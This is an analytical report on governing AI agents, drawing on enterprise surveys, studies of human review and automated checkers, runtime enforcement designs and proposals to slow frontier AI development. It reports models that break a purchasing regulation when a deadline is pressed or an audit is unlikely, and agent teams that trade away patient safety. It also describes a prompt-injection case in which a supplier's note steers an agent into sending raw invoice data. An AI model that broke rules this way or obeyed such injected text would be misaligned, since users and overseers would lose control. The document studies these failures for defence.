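
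About one company in five has mature governance for autonomous agents, according to an often-quoted Deloitte figure. It comes from *State of AI in the Enterprise*, which surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to *The Deloitte AI Report Every SMB Owner Needs to Read*, an online article for small businesses. This sample is far better than Smarsh's, but respondents judged their own company's maturity, and Deloitte advises companies on AI.

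According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), the main bottleneck between pilots and production at the large enterprises KPMG surveyed was the complexity of coordinating several agents. But 75% of the leaders surveyed considered security, compliance and auditability the most critical requirements for deploying agents. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) likewise calls governance a prerequisite for scale.

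### Sponsors, definitions and confidence

Token Security funded the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions. Zenity, which also sells agent security, commissioned the Alliance's survey on agents that exceed their permissions, which the Alliance announced as *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on Zapier's survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners, calls governance the biggest barrier to organisation-wide AI. Zapier sells automation software to the kinds of companies these respondents work for.

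Vendors can get a survey result that helps their sales without falsifying anything. If a security company asks only about security, respondents can't answer that the agent cost too much or that customers disliked it. Consultancies have a similar but weaker interest, since they can sell advice on whatever problem they find.

Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. In another survey, with the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 58% of organisations estimated they had between one and 100 agents. The Alliance thought its figures showed confusion about the definition. Pogorelec reports that more than half of Vanson Bourne's respondents had AI that could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval. But the survey covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, in which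 software repeats a fixed sequence of steps, so an old program that pays small invoices automatically might count.

"Governance" is just as vague, since it can mean a written policy, a committee, a monitoring program or software that blocks a payment. A shop with an excellent refund policy but no way to enforce it could honestly describe its governance as either mature or immature.

One person usually answers a survey for a whole company, and that person may not know what its agents do. In the survey that Token Security funded, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility and 82% had found unknown agents, so at least half did both. Their confidence may be justified, because a company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents than one that doesn't look. But it is weak evidence of how many agents remain undiscovered.

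The auditing firm Schellman found a similar contrast among 525 American professionals. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 74% believed their organisation could pass an AI audit, but the firm concluded that only 27% were ready. Schellman sells audits and chose the standard for readiness, so the 27% figure isn't neutral either. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that 90% of executives were confident in their visibility of AI tools. Okta, which sells identity software, calls them overconfident.

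### Which obstacles respondents name

Some academic researchers, who have no governance product to sell, have surveyed the people who build agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked builders of deployed agents to rank five kinds of difficulty. Only 29 people answered this question. Eleven (38%) ranked technical performance first, five (17%) ranked compliance and user trust first, and one (3%) ranked transparency and governance first.

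The choice of respondents made this result more likely. Engineers see technical problems every day, and the researchers counted only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so any project a legal department stopped earlier would have been left out. The categories also don't match the enforcement claim closely. Security comes under system integration, and technical performance includes speed and limited computing resources as well as reliability.

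The researchers' interviews with 20 teams show how much reliability and control overlap. Teams deployed imperfect agents by restricting them, for example by letting an agent read a system but not change it. In five cases, agents were hard to fit into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which limited what the agents could do or where the team could use them.

*AlphaEval* (2026), a paper on testing agents, includes a survey of 27 AI product companies linked to one start-up accelerator. Only four of them (15%) named safety or compliance risks as a core technical challenge, but 17 (63%) had low confidence because they lacked reliable ways to evaluate their product. The second result supports the enforcement claim more than the first does, because the "detect" step is weak if a company can't tell when its agent is wrong. Builders of software-engineering agents also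 named unreliable evaluation, along with safety trade-offs and instability when models change, in interviews held between February and May for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Most of them worked at large technology companies, so a lack of money or expertise probably isn't the whole explanation.

Business leaders give governance more weight. The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton asked nearly 1,000 of them to name up to three organisational causes of AI underperformance or failure. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that governance or compliance barriers were the most common choice, at 46%, followed by insufficient training. This is the best survey evidence for the enforcement claim. But the question covered only organisational causes, so unreliable models were presumably not an option. It also asked why AI had underperformed or failed, which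 is slightly different from why a company hadn't deployed it.

Other surveys point to different obstacles. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), about 20% of respondents said operating costs constrained their use of AI. In *Three Years Into GenAI, Enterprises Are Still Chasing Its True Transformative Value* (2026), the research firm Forrester blames employees' poor understanding of AI, the difficulty of measuring its effects, and adoption confined to separate departments. Even on AI governance, finance chiefs were most concerned about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management*.

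| Survey | Who answered | Control, security or compliance | Another obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 29 builders of deployed agents | 17% ranked compliance and trust first, 3% governance | 38% ranked technical performance first |
| *AlphaEval* | 27 AI product companies | 15% named safety or compliance | 63% lacked reliable evaluation |
| Grant Thornton | Nearly 1,000 business leaders | 46% named governance or compliance | Insufficient training came next |
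| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers | 36% named security, governance or regulation | |
| Onspring | 126 risk and compliance staff | 29% named data privacy as the top concern | 25% named accuracy |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because some respondents picked one main obstacle and others could choose several. Onspring, which sells compliance software, asked only about AI in compliance work. None of these surveys listed "we can't detect and stop violations" as an answer alongside cost, reliability, data and demand.

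Too much governance can also be a barrier. One manager might be unable to deploy a refund agent because nobody could stop it in time, while another might have a safe agent that a committee hasn't yet approved. Both might choose "governance barriers" in a survey, but only the first lacks enforcement capacity. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. A company with one delayed project out of 50 would count, and a control that already existed would have caused the delay.

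AWS heard a similar complaint when it interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports that some companies still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects. Some teams stop asking for approval when they have to wait a month for permission to run a two-week experiment. Automated checks, which AWS sells, might shorten the wait, but so might more frequent committee meetings.

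### Delay or deployment without controls

If weak enforcement were the main limit on deployment, most managers who considered their controls inadequate would be holding agents back. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 69% said that security concerns were slowing the adoption of agents. This is only partial support, because a company that slows adoption can still deploy agents.

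Most of the evidence suggests that companies adopt AI without waiting for their governance to catch up. EconoTimes reports that 77% of technology executives in an IBM survey said adoption had outpaced governance, and EY (2026) drew the same conclusion from its survey of senior AI executives. In Grant Thornton's survey, nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure, according to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*. So at least half must have been using autonomous AI without a tested plan.

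Employees can also use AI without their company's approval. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne's researchers that they had uploaded business information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, because blocking access "doesn't work".

Organisations are more careful with agents when the stakes are higher. Insurance Business reports that 95% of the organisations in Grant Thornton's survey don't let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review. In the survey that Token Security financed, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier actions, and only 13% reported fully autonomous operation. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, only 11% block the action automatically. Another 38% require a person's approval, and 24% require a log entry, which records the action but doesn't stop it.

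Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. The biggest companies also seem more satisfied with their controls. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 70% of respondents from companies with over $5 billion in revenue wanted better control, compared with 90% from smaller companies. This fits the enforcement claim, since the companies with the best controls may be the ones that can use the most agents. But large companies may also use more agents because they have more money, engineers and repetitive work to automate. The two surveys also used different samples and revenue cutoffs.

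Most of these surveys describe a single year, so they provide less evidence on whether the governance gap is widening. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi relay a comparison from IBM's annual study of data breaches, in which five of six AI governance controls became less common between 2025 and 2026. This may not reflect a general trend, because IBM studied organisations that had suffered a breach, and a different set each year. Their paper also misreported the Cloud Security Alliance's figures, which is a reason for caution about the IBM figures it relays.

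The surveys support the claim that a governance gap exists, but not any precise estimate of its size. Consultancies, vendors and their respondents might exaggerate it, but managers have little reason to invent agents that nobody monitors, and many admit to using autonomous AI without tested safeguards. The surveys don't support the claim that enforcement capacity is the main limit on deployment in general. It may well be the main limit on high-stakes work, where nearly all companies keep a person in charge, but they might do so because the law requires it or because the agents make too many mistakes. To find out, researchers could ask companies that had shelved an agent what would have changed their minds, with better controls as one of the options.

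## Experiments on human review and automated rule enforcement

A company that wants tighter control of its agents can have people or software check their work. Enforcement can keep pace with capability only if one of these methods still works when agents do more and harder work. Researchers tested both in 2026, and people did worse than many safety plans assume.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

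Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask most users to approve its commands, and they approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a website that reported the results, people blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

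Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that the checker would take over from manual approval for individual and team customers. The company reports that the checker matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, though Anthropic benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. Catching dangerous commands is not enough to show that a checker works well, because one that blocked everything would catch them all. Users were more careful with plans than with commands and rejected 39% of plans, perhaps because plans come up less often.

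Mistakes are harder to catch when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used an agent to do six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

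Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the repair itself took some of the extra time. When the previous task had visibly failed its checks, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden mistake, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that caution wears off quickly.

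Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern over months. They followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Developers updated the agents that year, so some of the extra trust may have been a reasonable response to better code. The researchers had no measure of code quality with which to check this.

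An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows more directly how misplaced trust affects accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

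The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, notes that it seems to depend on the task. There is better evidence that effort matters. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research of this kind uses artificial tasks. A professional who could lose a job over a mistake might check more carefully than a volunteer. But errors are usually rarer in real work than in experiments, which makes it harder to stay alert.

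### Better evidence for reviewers

People catch more violations when they can see more of what the agent has done. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
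|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from better arranging those facts may be due to chance, because the estimated effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to four points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions and took twice as long as with the simplest display.

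A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), users with a redesigned record of an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### Review under load

At the leading developers, people already read very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts.

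Asking people to review more could make matters worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action after $\ell$ earlier reviews is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before accuracy starts to fall. With $C=25$, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous actions arrived. Turan assumed this fatigue curve and didn't measure it, so the exact percentages mean little. But Anthropic's test also found that people caught less as requests accumulated.

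Some users avoid reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, because it could otherwise ask hundreds of times in a session.

The amount of review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system better indicated which answers were doubtful.

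A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known errors to the queue and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

### Whether agents follow rules on their own

Companies would need less review if agents followed the rules in their instructions. In August 2026, Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested whether 12 models would do so (*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, 2026). Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of printer toner. Its instructions mentioned a state regulation that purchases over $1,000 should go to suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier without a certificate charged $2,800, and the cheapest with one charged $5,200.

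The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information they gave the assistant about fines. Across all combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. When the rule was a direct command and the instructions didn't mention a fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time.

In another version, the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rate fell from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled what the company would save by breaking the rule, so breaking it was the cheaper choice when an audit was unlikely. People sometimes react in the same way. In one study, parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine.

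Deadlines caused the worst failures. With a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, every model complied 9% of the time or less when an employee said the purchase was urgent. The researchers then added an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, but no other model exceeded 45%.

These models aren't the strongest available now, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. The violations were usually easy to see, since in 96% of 6,743 cases the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. Software can also look up a supplier's certificate, so a company could block every large order to an uncertified supplier without relying on the model's judgment.

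Adding agents doesn't necessarily improve supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

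Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. For the two least capable models, the gaps were one and five points. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or assume that a better model will close the gap.

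Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, noticed fewer dangers, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the gap in the news task less well.

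Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. In the best arrangement, one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, so it could fix problems wherever they arose. The manager also wrote a safety document at the start, which made the other agents more cautious. The experiment used only Claude models, so other developers' models may respond differently.

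### Checking each action before it takes effect

Runtime enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to comply. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a customer $400. The enforcement software then does the following:

1. It intercepts the request before it reaches the payment system.
2. It identifies the agent, the person or company it acts for, and the authority it has.
3. It compares the payment with the rules and with the agent's earlier actions.
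4. It allows the payment, blocks it or sends it to a person.
5. It logs the request, the decision and the rule that applied.

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that reduces each request to who is acting, what they want to do and what the action would affect. It ignores credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust, and it blocks the action if no rule permits it or if the software fails. A permission can also come with a duty. For example, an agent may install a program only if it then notifies the head of security by a deadline, and the software raises an alarm if the agent doesn't.

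Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough to check every action. But the prototype only simulates verifying credentials, and Joshi and colleagues are still working on connecting it to the systems companies use.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

Checking each action separately can miss a violation that several actions produce together. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. It has permission to read invoices, write files and email this auditor, so each action passes the check, even though together they send the auditor the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

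Kaptein and colleagues explain why common controls miss such cases. Instructions make a violation less likely but cannot block it. Access control could remove the agent's access to email, but then the agent couldn't send the totals either. A content filter might detect a social security number in an email but would have no record that the agent had read a restricted database beforehand.

Sometimes the history involves more than one agent. At a bank, an advisory agent that has seen a confidential deal might send a trading agent a request for help. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, so the software needs both agents' records to detect a violation.

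The simplest rule that uses history is a running total, like the limit that could have stopped Knight Capital's orders. The invoice case requires software that tracks where each file came from. If an agent makes a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1,\dots,z_k$, its recorded ancestry $L(z')$ includes the ancestry of every input:

$$L(z')\supseteq L(z_1)\cup\dots\cup L(z_k)$$

The software therefore links report.csv to the raw invoice rows, whatever the file is called. The totals come from the same rows, so the software also needs a record of how the agent processed those rows, or it would block the file the user wanted. If the record is incomplete, the software returns "unknown" and doesn't treat the action as safe.

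Hossain and colleagues tested this design with two small open models. Without the software, attacks led to forbidden effects in 52 of 120 runs for one model and 58 of 120 for the other. With it, those counts fell to six and seven, and each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

In a separate test, the software detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps. It detected only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier events, and 51 when it received only part of the record.

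Other designs have done well on small tests. *VIGIL* (2026) detected 69 of 72 rule-breaking runs and wrongly flagged eight of 80 harmless ones. An AI model judging the same runs missed 24 violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker that takes less than a millisecond per action. Its developers tested it on completed recordings of 60 violation cases and 60 safe ones.

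General-purpose rules do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that in a replay of recorded runs, such rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Few companies would accept that many interruptions, so someone has to write rules for each kind of work. Real companies also have incomplete records and staff who need exceptions, so any of these designs could perform worse there than in the laboratory.

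### Governed and ungoverned capability

Enforcement software can block only the actions that pass through it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) compares the set $E$ of everything a system can do with the set $G$ of everything its rules cover. *Governed capability* is the overlap, $E\cap G$. *Ungoverned capability*, $E\setminus G$, is what the system can do that no rule covers. $G\setminus E$, which McCann calls "governance theater", is what the rules cover but the system can't do.

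In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, but a filter checks only its email. The agent could still leak sensitive data through the browser by putting it in a web address, which is ungoverned capability. If the filter also looks for credit-card numbers that the agent has no way to obtain, that check is theatre. Each new tool lets an agent do more, but the rules cover the tool only if someone remembers to extend them.

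McCann proposes building systems in which the agent's code can only request actions and a single gate carries them out. A newly connected tool is then behind the gate from the start, so the gate's coverage grows with the agent's capability.

McCann goes too far in arguing that behavioural monitoring is bound to fail. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a monitor doesn't have to predict everything a program might do. It can hold a single $400 refund and check it against a $100 limit, much as McCann's gate would.

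A gate that checks every action can still allow unsafe ones. If its rules let the browser open any address, sensitive data can get out. McCann accepts that a gate will enforce a bad policy and that choosing a good one takes human judgment.

### Proposals for law at machine speed

Some proposals go well beyond what anyone has tested. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a system that would find unregistered AI tools and then permit, modify, deny or escalate each action within 100 milliseconds. It would also suggest new rules as laws change. They checked the design on paper against three past incidents but haven't tested it in a company.

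Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose giving every agent a registered owner who is legally responsible for it. Software would check each action against machine-readable contracts and laws, and withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". This would fill a gap, because an access credential shows that an agent may enter a system but not who is liable for what it does there. But governments would have to set up registries, and lawyers would have to help turn laws into code. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

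### How far AI can speed up enforcement

Anthropic's test is the strongest evidence that enforcement can grow with capability. The automated checker caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it wasn't subject to fatigue. A company can run such a checker on every action. Better models may also be better at checking and investigating. AI agents, for example, helped analyse a break-in at Hugging Face. If this continues, checking will depend less on human time. For clear rules such as spending limits, that weakens the claim that capability grows faster than enforcement.

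Many important rules are too vague for software to enforce as written. Software can enforce a refund limit of $100, but it can't enforce "treat loyal customers fairly" until someone decides what that means. Turan had an AI model play three types of reviewer and classify 125 actions by risk. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may differ less or more than these simulated ones. But if people disagree about a rule, turning one person's view into code makes enforcement consistent without settling the disagreement.

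Automated checkers also make mistakes, and a fixed error rate does more damage as agents do more. If agents attempt $N$ actions, a share $\pi$ of them are violations and the checker catches a share $r$ of those, the number it misses is

$$M=N\pi(1-r)$$

Anthropic's checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If agents attempted ten times as many actions, its miss rate would have to fall to 1.1% to keep the number of missed violations constant.

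False alarms become a problem when violations are rare. In one test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and five of 120 harmless actions, so nearly all its alerts were correct. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation and the same rates held, the monitor would correctly flag about 89 violations in 100,000 actions and wrongly flag about 4,200 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its alerts would be correct, and the people sorting through them would face the same fatigue as before.

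Even with a perfect checker, someone must have the authority to act on its findings or to let the software act automatically. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a Schellman finding that 42% of organisations give authority over AI governance to one role, and add that the person in that role often can't halt a deployment. They misreported another survey, so their account needs confirmation. OpenAI's containment failure in September is firmer evidence that detection isn't enough, since the run continued for hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

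## Models and proposals for slowing AI development

The governance gap can narrow if control improves faster or if capability grows more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies soon agreed. Supporters call this *pacing*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as taking enough time to make each model safe, not as a halt to training.

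### The proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and by September there were 1,386.

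Amodei's September plan had three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the speed of development, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. These companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, accept embedded evaluators, and submit to tests by examiners who could block training as well as release. The law would also block models whose capabilities had grown without matching gains in safety.

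The most novel element is a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successor. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement, in which each new model helps the next one arrive sooner.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is longer than the wait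 itself.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two US federal proposals, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 32-fold in that time.

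A California bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect sooner. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the share of computing power that very large developers may use for frontier research and development from April 1, 2027. It would also bar them from using a new model to automate that research for a set period. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

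### When rivals can hold back

Signatories and legislators assume that companies won't slow down by themselves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when that is true. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Firm $i$'s capability, $A_i$, is the total of its past development, and $A_j$ is its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1.

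There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, it strikes at a constant rate $h$ per year. (In the full model, the rate can rise as capability gets further ahead.) Until then, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i=e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$$

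where $\alpha$ is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits and $\beta$ is how strongly its rival's capability lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so both firms earn more if both advance equally.

Suppose the firms start level, with capability exactly matching safety. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed $g$, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without risk. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate $\alpha-\beta$ until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of $r$, each dollar of current profit is then worth

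$$\text{pacing: }\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}\qquad\text{racing: }\frac{1}{r+h-(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Racing is worth more than pacing when the extra growth outweighs the risk, or $h<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Pacing then breaks down, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing by choosing to race, whatever its rival does.

At higher levels of risk, both firms would prefer to pace, but each may still be tempted to cheat. Developers often have stronger models than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, $L$, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races therefore builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

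Under their Proposition 4, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. If one firm is racing, the other loses profits by slowing down and does nothing to reduce the risk, because the racing firm's model is already beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

Pacing can be an equilibrium too, depending on the risk. When $h$ is at least $(1-g)\alpha$, cheating brings no gain even if the rival never responds, so pacing can hold at any lag. Between the two cutoffs, cheating is beneficial if the rival never finds out but not if the rival soon starts racing too, so pacing can hold only if the lag is short enough.

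For illustration, take $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.4$, $r=0.5$ and $g=0.5$, all invented numbers. The longest lag at which pacing can hold is then:

| Yearly chance of disaster if firms race | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 18% | Pacing can't hold |
| 19% | 2 months |
| 22% | 11 months |
| 26% | 2 years |
| 33% or more | Any lag |

Better verification makes restraint easier to sustain when the risk of disaster is in the middle range. At a yearly risk of 22%, pacing fails if rivals hide their progress for a year, but it can succeed if evaluators inside each company reveal that progress within six months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that METR's staff could do this, which is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators.

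But verification only makes pacing possible. Racing remains an equilibrium, so the firms still need something to move them from racing to pacing, such as a law or a joint announcement. Verification also achieves nothing if the firms think the risk is low. They count only their own lost profits, so in this example they would race at a 10% yearly chance of disaster, a risk few members of the public would accept.

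Progress in safety research also helps, because it narrows the difference in growth between pacing and racing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the constant-risk version, both cutoffs halve. However, $g$ is an input to the model, so we can't use the model to predict whether companies would use extra time to make AI safer.

### What extra time can buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one laboratory that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of control over AI. The development deadline limits how late each level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't catch up.

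Gan compares six rules, most of them based on suggestions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing development:

| Rule | What the laboratory must do | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares of computing power to customers and safety research | How the laboratory classifies its computing |
| Pause for customers only | Stop research and use all computing power to serve customers | That no computing trains or improves models |
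| Pause with safety research | Move computing power from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and safety research is genuine |
| Research lag | Use older models for capability research | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research | How the laboratory classifies its computing |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the hazard would exceed the cap | The hazard itself |

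The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that this research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of all later models by the same proportion. The main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to these and related judgments. At the fitted productivity, a month of research with 5% of the laboratory's computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

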